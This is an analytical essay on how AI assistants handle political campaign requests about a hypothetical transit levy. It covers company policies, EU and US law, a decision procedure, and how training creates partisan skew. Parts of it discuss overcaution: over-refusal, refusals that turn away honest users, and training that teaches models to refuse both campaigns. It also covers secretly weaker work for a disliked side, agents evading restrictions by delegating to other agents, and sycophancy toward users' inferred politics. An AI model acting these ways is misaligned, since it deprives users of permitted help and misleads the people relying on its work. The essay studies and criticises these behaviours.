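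The experiments on persuasion make OpenAI's leaflet ban hard to defend. An ordinary mailing changes few votes, people can read it before it goes out, and the No campaign can answer it. Caution is easier to justify with bots, whose claims nobody checks, and with appeals aimed at private fears. Neither company's rules fully reflect this difference. OpenAI prohibits both the leaflet and the bot. Anthropic permits a bot that identifies itself, but its rules don't settle whether appeals to private fears are allowed.

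### Politics and commercial marketing

OpenAI's campaign restrictions apply to candidates, parties and ballot measures, so a shoe company can ask for forty versions of an advert but a ballot measure campaign can't. This difference needs some justification, because free speech protections most clearly exist to defend political speech, and many people would think it odd to give shoe companies more freedom than political campaigns.

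One reason to be stricter about politics is that an election result binds everyone. Someone who buys bad shoes after reading a misleading advert has wasted only their own money and can often return the shoes. If a misleading text decides the levy, the people who never believed it must also pay the tax or go without the buses. Voters also get worse feedback than shoppers. A shopper can tell whether the shoes hurt, but few people will ever know whether the city would have been better off with the other result.

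US federal law forbids deceptive commercial advertising, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against it. No general federal law forbids false political claims, such as those about a tax or a candidate, partly because courts are wary of letting officials decide which political claims are true. A private company can set a higher standard without giving the government that power.

These reasons justify stricter rules on political deception more clearly than they justify a ban on honest campaign emails. They don't show that commercial persuasion is safe. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, manipulation improved some results in finance and health, but did not clearly do so on policy. A lonely person may suffer more from taking out an expensive loan at a chatbot's urging than from reading a slanted leaflet about buses.

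It can also be hard to tell whether an advert counts as campaigning. A construction company that advertises the benefits of new bus lanes during the levy campaign may be promoting its business, the levy or both. OpenAI counts implied advocacy as campaigning, so the company can't avoid the restrictions by leaving out "Vote Yes", but somebody has to decide what the advert implies. Anthropic's deception rules don't require that decision, because they forbid both fake customers and fake constituents.

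### What the EU AI Act adds

Company policies add to what the law already requires. Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned marketing or using AI that works through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable.

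A misleading leaflet about a $90 tax would probably not meet that test, because significant harm would be hard to show. A bot that pressed confused pensioners to donate their savings would come much closer to meeting it. The Act is therefore poorly suited to ordinary political manipulation, which often does a little harm to many people.

The Act also classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence an election, a referendum or the way people vote. The provider's duties include managing the system's risks, keeping records and making human oversight possible. The category excludes tools whose output voters don't encounter directly, such as software that organises a campaign's logistics. A texting bot built to win votes is high-risk, while a general assistant that a volunteer uses for a leaflet probably isn't. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package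 of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moves the date to 2 December 2027.

The Act's transparency rules, originally due to start on 2 August 2026, affect more everyday uses. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to AI unless it is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Publishers must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign that checks its leaflet and puts its name to it could therefore avoid disclosing that AI generated the text. OpenAI, by contrast, makes no such exception for campaigns that use human review.

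### Limits in American law

No US federal statute sets general rules for AI-written campaign messages, and the main federal limits come from older laws. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent before using them.

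The Federal Election Commission considered new rules on AI and declined in September 2024. It instead confirmed that the existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate or party applies whatever technology someone uses. That law covers federal candidates, so it wouldn't stop the Yes campaign from sending a fake message in the name of the No campaign, though state fraud or impersonation laws might.

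More than half of US states have passed laws on deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video in elections. Some require a label, and others ban certain content near an election. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California ban on deceptive election deepfakes for violating the First Amendment, which limits how far such laws can go. Most of these laws would not cover a text-only leaflet.

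The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so OpenAI may refuse to help with a campaign email that the government couldn't lawfully ban. The strictest rule the levy volunteers face will therefore often be in a software company's terms of service. If they dislike it, they can switch to another supplier, provided there is a good enough one without the same rule.

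## A procedure for deciding how to respond

A volunteer who asks an assistant to "make this leaflet hit harder" expects an answer in seconds. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation, their intent or what will happen to the text. A workable procedure therefore has to depend on details the assistant can see, such as a figure in the draft, the name at the bottom or a request for fifty versions, rather than on the volunteer's honesty or the merits of the leaflet's cause.

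### Five questions in order

The table lists five questions in the order an assistant should ask them. Some answers mean the assistant won't write that part of the message, whatever the other answers are. Others only call for more care.

| Question | Answers that settle the matter | Answers that call for more care |
|---|---|---|
| Are the claims true? | A claim is false, or true claims add up to a false impression | The assistant can't check a claim |
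| Is the speaker real and the sponsor honest? | The speaker is invented or hasn't agreed, or the campaign hides its role | The sponsor's name says little about who is paying |
| Does the message exploit a weakness? | It works on the confusion, loneliness or private fears of the people who will get it | The wording is emotional |
| What personal data selects the audience? | The campaign may not lawfully use the data, or uses it to find vulnerable people | The data are lawful but bought or inferred |
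| How many messages are wanted, and will a person review them? | A bot hides that it is AI | There are many versions, or nobody will read them before voters do |

A problem with one part of a request is rarely a reason to refuse all of it. If the Yes leaflet warns without any basis that the buses will stop by spring, the assistant removes the warning and writes the rest.

Checking in this order saves work. If a letter's author doesn't exist, the assistant doesn't need to consider how many letters the campaign wants. Correcting a false claim often removes an unfair appeal to fear as well, so the assistant checks whether the message is true before checking whether it exploits a weakness. The assistant can judge claims and speakers largely from the draft, but it learns about mailing lists and quantities only if the user mentions them. OpenAI and Anthropic agree about invented speakers and disagree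 mostly about the last two rows, where OpenAI refuses many requests that Anthropic would allow.

The assistant won't know whether many claims are true. Suppose a volunteer for the No campaign says that the transit agency's last two projects ran over budget, and the assistant can't find the accounts. The assistant should write the line for the leaflet and tell the volunteer separately that the claim needs a source before the leaflet is printed.

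The assistant can ask questions, but not about motives. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told the model never to decide whether to refuse by asking users about their intent. A question like "Are you trying to mislead anyone?" insults honest people and doesn't identify dishonest ones, who will say no. For a fundraising message, "Who is matching these gifts?" is a better question because the answer goes into the message, where the person named can see it and object.

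The number of versions a campaign orders matters because errors add up. Suppose the assistant misses a mistake in one draft out of fifty. A campaign that orders one leaflet has a 2 percent chance of getting a bad one. If it orders fifty versions, the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, and two thousand versions will contain about forty bad ones. A large order doesn't make the campaign dishonest, so the assistant shouldn't refuse because of it, but it should ask who will check the texts.

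OpenAI describes this sort of guidance as a decision rubric, which helps a model choose consistently "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". Two careful people could still disagree about whether a particular line exploits a fear, but that is easier to resolve than a disagreement about whether a request feels manipulative.

### Four kinds of answer

The assistant should fully help with most requests, writing the best text it can without adding warnings. If part of a request is unacceptable, it can change that part and explain the change, as in "I replaced the line about a spring shutdown because the agency forecasts only cuts to two night routes." It can also complete the rest and say what it left out. If the central purpose is the problem, it should refuse plainly and offer an alternative. In each case, it should depart from the request only as far as it must.

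An alternative is only useful if it serves the user's legitimate goal. In one of the 2025 Spec's examples, a user wants posts that stir up anti-government feeling among young British adults by dwelling on their economic anxieties. The recommended reply declines and offers posts about personal finance and the British economy for a broad audience, which are of little use to someone who wants to criticise the government. The model could have offered a post for the general public attacking the government's economic record, which the same rule allowed. In a better example, a user wants to play on a neighbour's insecurities about the mayor, and the Spec's reply offers a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at the neighbour personally.

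The assistant shouldn't lecture the user, even if it then helps. The Spec gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and counts it as a violation if the model opens with ethical questions. In the levy case, the assistant might give the No volunteer three paragraphs on the value of public transport before the leaflet. Voters would never see those paragraphs, so the lecture wouldn't protect anyone. A lecture also doesn't justify writing a text that the assistant should refuse to write, and the Spec makes the same point about an extremist pamphlet with a disclaimer.

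Practical advice is different because it helps with the task. An assistant can warn the volunteer that the Yes campaign will easily rebut a particular line, and the volunteer can still keep it. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the October 2026 Spec, OpenAI wants its model to point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but not to treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

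Secretly doing weaker work is worse than lecturing. If an assistant dislikes the levy and gives the Yes volunteer a dull leaflet, the volunteer will probably assume this is the best it can do. A refusal would at least have sent them to another assistant or a human writer. The 2025 Spec told the model to say when it couldn't follow an instruction and then try to follow the rest. An honest leaflet may well be less persuasive than the one the volunteer asked for, but the assistant should tell them what it left out.

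An assistant can also say it is refusing a request and then fulfill it anyway. The Spec's example is a model that declines to help with a bomb and then calculates the bomb's volume as a geometry exercise. In a campaign, the assistant might say, "I can't target lonely people, but here is a warm message for anyone who spends their evenings alone."

### Six requests from the levy campaigns

The No campaign wants a persuasive five-minute speech for a rally on Saturday. The assistant should help fully, because a real person will deliver the speech to people who know which side they are hearing. The speech can leave out the nurse at the bus stop and focus on the $900 a typical household would pay over ten years, since nobody expects a No rally to present both sides. Only a complete ban on campaigning, like the one Anthropic had in 2024, would rule out this help.

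The Yes campaign wants its leaflet translated into Spanish, with a new argument for renters near Route 4. The translation is straightforward, but the volunteer suggests adding "Renters pay nothing." Landlords may pass on some of the tax, so the assistant should instead write "The bill goes to your landlord, who may raise your rent to cover part of it." The volunteer doesn't read Spanish and so can't check the text. The assistant can put an English version beside each sentence and suggest that a Spanish-speaking supporter read the leaflet before it is printed.

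Under the 2025 Spec, the model could translate a leaflet the user supplied, but writing new arguments aimed at renters might have counted as political targeting. A cautious model would have translated the leaflet without adding the arguments. Anthropic's current rules allow both the translation and the new arguments.

Next, the Yes volunteer asks for fifty variants of a text message, to test on 200 people each. The request is honest, but the test would be nearly worthless. Even if all fifty messages were equally good, luck alone would make the best one look about eight percentage points better than the average with groups that small. The assistant should explain this and suggest three or four messages that make different arguments, each tested on far more people.

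If the volunteer still wants fifty variants, the assistant can first write ten factual sentences, each with a source, and build every variant from those. A person can check ten sentences in half an hour and then skim the variants for misleading combinations, such as the daily cost without the yearly one. OpenAI's usage policy prohibits even a few such texts if the campaign will send them, while Anthropic's sets no limit on the number.

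The No volunteer then asks for a text to make pensioners who are anxious about money feel they could lose their homes. This is a problem because the campaign would choose people for their anxiety and then make it worse, even though the county foreclosed on only three of the city's 40,000 homes last year. Their age isn't the problem, and it is fair to tell a 70-year-old, "If you own a typical home, this levy adds $90 a year to your bill."

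Suppose the county also lets owners over 65 postpone their property tax until they sell. A leaflet for the No campaign can discuss the cost of the levy without mentioning this, but a text warning pensioners that they could lose their homes misleads them if it leaves this out. The assistant should decline to write that text and offer one about the yearly cost and what it means on a fixed income. Anthropic's rules allow the text about cost to target pensioners but are unclear about the frightening one, so this procedure is stricter than the policy's wording. The 2025 Spec might have barred even the text about cost unless it went to voters in general.

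Letters from invented residents are the easiest case. The assistant should refuse to write one letter from a made-up pensioner for the same reason it should refuse to write forty, and it can offer to help real supporters write their own. The decision is harder when a council clerk asks for ten fake letters to train staff to spot them. The 2025 Spec accepted that a model may give information for one purpose that it would refuse for another, such as describing common shoplifting methods to a shopkeeper. The assistant can write the ten letters with "training sample" in the body of each and street names that don't exist in the city. A No campaigner posing as a clerk would have to edit every letter before using it, and could have written ten letters without help in an afternoon.

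Finally, the Yes campaign wants instructions for a bot that will argue for the levy by text, with nobody checking its replies. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, models made about one inaccurate claim per conversation. At that rate, the 720 conversations in the earlier levy calculation would contain roughly 700 inaccurate claims. A bot that sticks to approved facts should make fewer, because many of the models in those experiments were instructed to give a lot of information.

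The assistant can write instructions for a campaign's texting bot if the bot identifies itself as AI in its first message, uses only facts the campaign has checked, passes other questions to a person and stops when asked. The assistant should decline if the campaign won't let the bot identify itself. OpenAI's rules prohibit the bot whether or not it identifies itself. Anthropic's guidance on agents prohibits automated influence operations and running multiple accounts to get around a platform's safeguards, so it would also prohibit a bot that texts under forty residents' names.

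### A voter who asks for persuasion

In all six requests, the campaign wants to persuade people outside the conversation. But in the 2025 Spec's "change my view" case, a 41-year-old father who leans towards Candidate X wants the arguments for himself. The Spec rejects both a flat refusal and a tailored argument, and approves only general arguments for Candidate Y with some neutral information on the subjects he cares about.

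Most objections to tailored persuasion don't apply to this man, because he asked for it, knows that it is one-sided, can argue back and can stop whenever he likes. The remaining objection is OpenAI's worry that a campaigner could pose as him to get a message to send to thousands of other fathers.

The experiments suggest that the impostor would gain little from a tailored answer. Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to people's characteristics were no more persuasive than untailored ones. The same evidence suggests that a general answer would be nearly as persuasive for the real father, but it would be less relevant. He asked about AI policy, and a general case against X might be mostly about farm subsidies.

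The same test works whether the person asking is the father or an impostor. The assistant can give any answer that would be acceptable if a campaign openly mailed it to someone like the father. It could describe Candidate Y's plans for AI in schools, but not tell him "Your daughters will have to live with your mistake." An impostor who copied the answer would have an honest letter to parents, which they could have requested directly under Anthropic's rules.

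OpenAI's rule barred tailored political letters even when they were honest. It had to be stricter because users could have got around that ban by posing as the recipient. The disagreement is therefore about whether an honest letter aimed at fathers does harm. If it doesn't, the assistant doesn't need to work out whether a user who claims to be a father really is one.

People do make honest requests of this kind, especially about measures like the levy. Before the midterms, Anthropic found that about 0.01 percent of American conversations on its consumer app asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5 percent of American conversations on the app on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests such as judicial races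 and ballot measures. If a voter leaning towards No asks to have their mind changed, the assistant can make the best honest case for the levy, say that it is one-sided, and then offer the case against it.

### The party-swap rule

A voter leaning towards Yes should get the same service. Under the party-swap rule, switching the side a request serves should not change which of the four kinds of answer the user gets, how good the writing is or how many caveats come with it, unless a relevant fact changes too.

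Suppose the Yes leaflet gives the typical cost as $90 a year and the No leaflet gives it as $900 a year. The assistant should correct only the No leaflet, because only that figure is false. If the No leaflet instead says "$900 over ten years", the assistant should leave it unchanged. If the assistant adds the yearly cost there for perspective, it should also add the ten-year cost to the Yes leaflet.

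A campaign's party is not a relevant fact in this sense. The assistant can check each claim directly, and once it has, knowing the party adds almost nothing. This holds even though chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in the Nature study by Lin, Rand and colleagues. Checking conservative drafts harder would also turn up more errors on that side, which the assistant might take as proof that its suspicion was right.

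Swapping the words "Yes" and "No" doesn't always produce a fair comparison. The Yes campaign has no use for a text telling anxious pensioners that they will lose their homes. The closest Yes equivalent is the leaflet for people who live alone and worry about crime. Both target people based on a private fear, so an assistant that declines one should decline the other.

An assistant can also learn which side the user is on from its memory of earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study by researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, examined the effect of this memory. In the last days before the midterms, 160 users in five states put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating the questions helps separate the effect of a user's history from the ordinary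 variation between answers. The study covered voters' questions, not campaign work, but memory could affect a leaflet in the same way. An assistant can reasonably use memory to fill in the campaign's name and address, but it shouldn't use it to decide how much effort to put into the leaflet.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher et al., 2025) challenges neutrality on a more basic level, arguing that every political topic forces some kind of position-taking and that staying silent also takes a side. Often nobody can establish whether something is neutral. The paper also reports arguments that neutrality is technically unachievable at present, partly because the training data and the people who score a model's answers may be biased, often unintentionally.

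The levy example shows a limit of the party-swap rule. An assistant that refuses to write leaflets for either campaign treats them identically, but the refusal hurts the No campaign more, because it relies on volunteers while the Yes campaign has downtown employers who can pay a writer. The assistant could make up for this by giving the No campaign extra help, but it would then be deciding which campaign deserved more help.

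People's politics also affect which facts they consider relevant. A Yes supporter may think an honest account of the levy has to mention carbon emissions, while a No supporter may think emissions have nothing to do with it. One side calls the levy an "investment" and the other calls it a "tax increase". The assistant can use each campaign's term in that campaign's leaflet and the ballot's term in a neutral summary, although an official chose the ballot's term and it may not be neutral either.

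The rule also misses any bias that the assistant applies equally to both sides. An assistant that wrote every leaflet in a dry, technical style would satisfy the rule, though that style would suit some kinds of voters and campaigners better than others.

These are good reasons not to advertise an assistant as politically neutral, but weaker reasons to abandon the rule. The rule only requires an assistant to be even-handed, like a printer who charges both campaigns the same price. The printer may have strong views on the levy, and one campaign may find the price harder to afford, but charging them different amounts would still be worse. Fisher and colleagues themselves explore ways to approximate neutrality, which they think could be practical and valuable depending on the context. If silence favors one side, as they argue, refusing isn't automatically the safe choice, and an assistant needs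 as good a reason to refuse a leaflet as to write one.

### What one conversation cannot show

Suppose the No volunteer accepts the mild text about the yearly cost and then sends it only to people whose purchases suggest they are anxious about money. The assistant did nothing wrong and will never find out how the volunteer used the text. It also can't tell whether the volunteer put the frightening line back, whether a construction company is paying for the Yes leaflet, or whether thirty-nine other accounts asked for a similar letter that morning.

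The 2025 Spec left problems such as spam mainly to the rest of the company's system, because they depend on how people use a text after the model writes it. A company can also respond more gradually than a model. Under its usage policy, Anthropic can warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. A volunteer who breaks a rule by accident can get a warning, which is better than an assistant treating every volunteer as a suspect.

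When violations are rare, an assistant that refuses on suspicion can turn away many more honest users than violators. Anthropic's figures before the midterms imply roughly one violation of its election rules for every 250 conversations about elections. At that rate, an assistant that spotted every violator and wrongly suspected only one honest user in twenty would still turn away about twelve honest people for each violator it stopped. Investigators with the same error rate would do less damage, because they could look at an account's other activity before acting.

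An assistant should still act on what it can see. If a user asks for a twelfth letter under a twelfth name, the assistant can see the pattern in the conversation. Agents can often see more. For example, an agent scheduling posts from forty accounts has the list of accounts. But an agent can also hide the pattern by giving forty other agents one letter each to write. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 Spec tells the model not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, which would cover this.

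Account-level review can also miss activity spread across several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that people who abuse its models typically combine them with websites and social media accounts, and seldom keep to one platform. If an operator gets twenty letters from ChatGPT and twenty from Claude, each company sees only half of them. The city council receives all forty and can write back to the people whose names are on them.

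## Training a model to apply the rules evenly

A rule such as "treat both levy campaigns alike" is easy to write, but training a model to follow it takes thousands of scored examples. A preference for one side can enter unintentionally at nearly every stage.

### From a written policy to a habit

A language model first learns to continue text. At this stage it has no policy on campaigning, so if someone gives it the first half of an angry leaflet, it will write the second half. Developers then train it on example responses. In the levy example, a writer might answer the request for forty invented letters with a short refusal and an offer to write one letter for the campaign to sign. The model learns the general form quickly, but writers can't cover every request.

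Reinforcement learning covers more requests because the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. In the classic version, people compare two answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula:

probability that raters prefer A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

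Using a general language model with written instructions as the grader costs much less than paying people to read leaflets.

These methods may never show the assistant the policy itself. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024, teaches the model the policy's text. A model that reasons in writing before it answers receives a request with the relevant rules and reasons about how they apply. A second model, which also has the rules, selects the best results. Developers then remove the rules from the requests and train the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so it learns to recall the rules when the request doesn't include them. They then use reinforcement learning, with a grader that has access to the rules.

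OpenAI says this technique helps but isn't a complete solution, partly because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, it might learn to refuse any political text that mentions pensioners. It would then be right to refuse a message designed to frighten them about losing their homes, but it would also wrongly refuse one that tells them what the levy costs.

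Anthropic starts from Claude's constitution and uses character training, which it first applied to Claude 3. Staff write a trait in the first person, and Claude writes messages where the trait is relevant. Claude then writes several answers to each message and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic trains a preference model on these rankings and uses that model to train Claude. No human has to compare the answers, but researchers choose the traits and check how each one changes Claude's behaviour.

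### What the companies have disclosed about political requests

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists seven of the political traits Anthropic has used since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. In another, Claude promises not to produce targeting strategies based on ideology, or rhetoric that could "sow division" or be used in political adverts.

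The promise about adverts suited Anthropic's 2024 ban on campaigning, but it conflicts with the current usage policy, which lets the Yes campaign order a leaflet. Anthropic may have dropped the promise, since it says it regularly revises the traits and by April 2026 it was testing whether Claude helped with legitimate campaign content. If it hasn't, training will push Claude towards refusing leaflets that the policy allows, or towards writing dull ones. Changing a usage policy doesn't change how a released model behaves until somebody retrains it.

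Anthropic's standards for political balance apply to its own apps, not to a campaign's texting bot built on Claude, which only has to comply with the usage policy.

OpenAI has published more detailed rules on political content but less about how it teaches them. It tries to write the Model Spec no more than about three months ahead of what its models do, and admits that training sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts the Spec. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI says its current models don't fully reflect the October 2026 version and that it is exploring new training methods. Neither company's account gives the party balance of its raters or training examples.

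### Where a partisan skew can enter

*IssueBench* (2025) tested models on realistic requests for writing help and found that all of them leaned towards Democratic voters' positions across 20 American issues. Its results could not show why. Several stages of training could contribute, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

One source of uneven treatment is the text from which a model first learns. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after it was trained as an assistant. The earlier version continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The later version summarised the arguments on both sides. Tam also measured an internal pattern that distinguishes Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress. Across 84 prompts,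 training shrank the range of this measure more than fourfold but left the pattern in place. Tam argues that a model which infers a user's party can start producing partisan text again.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models gave left-leaning answers by default but moved strongly to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican. This shift is a worry for campaign work, since volunteers make their side obvious.

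Later training seems to add to models' left lean. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), models without assistant training already made mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, but they usually leaned less than finished chatbots.

Reward models also begin as language models and keep some of what they learned in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reward models by having them score one-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama favoured words like "freedom", and those built on Google's Gemma favoured words like "love". The difference persisted when the researchers trained both kinds on the same human preferences. These words express broad values rather than party positions, but a reward model that favours "freedom" might well give a higher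 score to a leaflet about keeping your own money.

Raters can introduce a skew without noticing. Suppose they compare a lively leaflet with a hedged one for each campaign. For the Yes campaign, 70 percent prefer the lively version, but only 50 percent do for the No campaign, whose message fewer of them like. By the formula above, the lively Yes leaflet scores 0.85 (the natural logarithm of 70/30) higher than the hedged one, while the two No leaflets score the same.

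In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of each answer by e^(*k* × score), where *k* is how strongly the developer optimizes for the score. If the model starts out writing lively leaflets half the time for both campaigns and *k* is 3, it ends up writing them 93 percent of the time for Yes and still 50 percent for No. Training has turned a 20-point difference among raters into a 43-point difference in how often the two campaigns' volunteers receive lively leaflets.

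*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar result for flattery, which training amplifies if raters prefer answers that agree with the user. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models often rely on such quirks more heavily than the people whose choices they learned from. Neither paper traces a model's political lean to its raters' party, so it is plausible but unproven that partisan skew arises this way. The lean also need not be to the left. Elle compared seven reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys and found that the models most closely matched people from the South who had less formal education.

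AI graders have their own political leanings. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three of them on a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and a balanced one. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, the average scores were 50, −62 and 15.5, respectively. The graders easily told the answers apart, but they placed the balanced one somewhat to the left. If that answer was in fact balanced, a model trained to score zero with these graders would end up slightly to the right.

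Graders can also mistake a polite reply for a helpful one. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Such a grader could pass a pair in which the Yes volunteer got a leaflet and the No volunteer got only a polite summary of the levy.

A grader's assigned role can also affect its ratings. Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, asked six small open models to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. Half the tweets used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear. Models told to answer as a left-leaning user gave these an average of 2.4, and models told to answer as a right-leaning user gave them 3.4. For the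 plainer tweets, the ratings from the two roles differed by less than 0.1.

The pattern was weaker for news articles, with gaps of about 0.5 and 0.2. The tweets all concerned one war, so their larger gap may partly reflect which side the loaded tweets took. Still, a developer who has a grader play "a typical voter" should expect the choice of voter to matter most for emotional leaflets, which are the hardest to judge.

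Training on slanted examples can make a model less even-handed even when the slants point in different directions. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on political writing in four styles, two progressive and two conservative. The model then treated opposing requests evenly in 49.8 percent of test pairs, compared with 82.0 percent for the same model without this training, apparently because it had learned to slant its writing.

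Vague words in a policy let all these leanings affect grading more. "Divisive" could describe the No campaign's attack on the transit board's pay rise, or the Yes campaign's claim that homeowners are abandoning nurses. A grader will probably apply the word more readily to the message it is biased against. "Misinformation" causes a similar problem with forecasts. If the agency predicts that ridership will rise by 15 percent and the No campaign predicts in its leaflet that it will fall, nobody can yet show that either forecast is false, but a grader may treat the official figure as the truth.

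There is little direct evidence on such policy words, but there is some on a comparable term, "terrorism". *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models labeled a hypothetical attack as terrorism more readily if the attacker was Muslim or right-wing than if the attacker was Christian or left-wing.

### Remedies and their costs

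The simplest remedy is to write training examples in pairs, so that every good leaflet for a levy has an equally good one against it. This doubles the work, and somebody must decide what counts as a counterpart. Phan and colleagues pair socialism with capitalism and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. Those are reasonable choices, but a grader who thinks one side of a pair deserves more criticism will see equal treatment as biased. The pairs also follow the American left and right, so they would be little help with a levy that some business owners support and others oppose.

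Developers can hide the party from the grader. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), an AI judge compared answers about international conflicts, and masking the countries' names changed its scores only slightly. The judge may have had little bias to begin with, or it may have recognised the countries from the context. Masking works best when two messages differ only in a name, such as reminders to vote from two candidates. Replacing "No on the Levy" with "Campaign B" doesn't hide the leaflet's side, because the text still argues against a tax. Masking also prevents the grader from checking facts about the people named, so a developer can use one grader to check facts with the names visible and another to score the writing with them hidden.

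Recruiting raters from several parties should help with the 70-to-50 problem. But if the developer averages their scores, the leaflet that annoys nobody may score highest, and that is rarely the one a campaign needs. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. People on that side are the natural judges of this, so No supporters could rate the No leaflets and Yes supporters the Yes leaflets. They would probably forgive exaggeration, so someone else would have to check the facts. Using a mix of AI graders costs less but doesn't correct a political lean they share. *PoliticsBench* chose its three judges for their different politics, and their average still put the balanced answer on the left.

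In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) make the grader's priorities visible. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Claude's constitution into 329 criteria and used weighted scores on 89 of them as the reward. The reward scores liberal and conservative argument separately, so a developer can see whether it favours one and correct it. Changing the weights on those two scores moved three open models left or right as intended, even on topics left out of training. In a test with gender-biased ratings, ordinary reward models reproduced most of the bias, while the weighted criteria reproduced much less of it.

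A developer could use the same weights to bias a model on purpose, and somebody still has to decide where the middle is. Some criteria also take a lot of computation to score. Detecting discrimination, for example, requires generating new answers to a changed version of the request.

Easier fixes are less effective. Harris and colleagues labelled each slanted example with its slant during training, then asked the model for unbiased writing. This raised even-handedness from 49.8 to 64.8 percent, still well below the score of the model that had never seen the slanted examples. Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to Claude's prompt. Paired answers became more similar in tone, but less helpful by about the same amount.

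### One pair from prompt to reward

Penalizing unequal treatment can, on its own, make both campaigns worse off, though it seems the most direct way to train the party-swap rule. Suppose a developer asks the model for two persuasive leaflets, one for a transit levy and one against it. The leaflet for the levy is lively and specific, while the one against it makes its case but spends half its length on the benefits of buses.

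A grader scores each leaflet's helpfulness from 0, a refusal, to 5, and gives the Yes leaflet 5 and the No leaflet 3. Phan and colleagues convert such scores into rewards as follows:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The Yes leaflet therefore earns 2 and the No leaflet −0.5, for a total of 1.5. A gap penalty subtracts the difference between the two scores, which is 2. The next table compares the possible results.

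| Result | Scores (Yes, No) | Gap penalty alone | Helpfulness reward alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively Yes, hedged No | 5, 3 | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both lively | 5, 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both hedged | 3, 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Both refused | 0, 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

With the gap penalty alone, two refusals score as high as two excellent leaflets. Refusing is also easier to learn than writing a better No leaflet, so training may well lead the model to refuse both requests. Adding the helpfulness reward makes two lively leaflets the best result by a wide margin.

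The developer still has to choose how heavily to weigh the gap. If the penalty counts double, the original pair scores −2.5 and two hedged leaflets score −1, so weakening the Yes leaflet raises the score. In this example, that happens at any weight above 1.25. Two lively leaflets would still score highest, but a model learns from the answers it produces, and it may learn to hedge if it rarely writes a good No leaflet.

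Phan and colleagues reward each one-sided answer for being helpful, whichever side it serves, rather than directly penalizing a gap between the sides. For neutral requests such as "Tell me about gun control", another grader compares the answer with two reference answers, one slanted left and one slanted right, and awards up to 4 points for falling midway between them. It multiplies that score by up to 3 points for substance. A balanced, informative answer earns 12, a balanced but vague one earns 4, an informative but heavily slanted one earns 3, and an unusable one earns 0, however balanced it is.

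They used about 500 prompts of each kind to train Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model. On a separate set of paired topics, its helpfulness score rose from 52 to 95 percent and its score for consistent tone from 21 to 62 percent. A different company's model did the final scoring, so the improvement isn't only a result of fitting the training grader. The weak point is the reference answers, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. If its left-wing version is subtle and its right-wing version is a caricature, the model will learn to treat the midpoint between them as neutral when it isn't.

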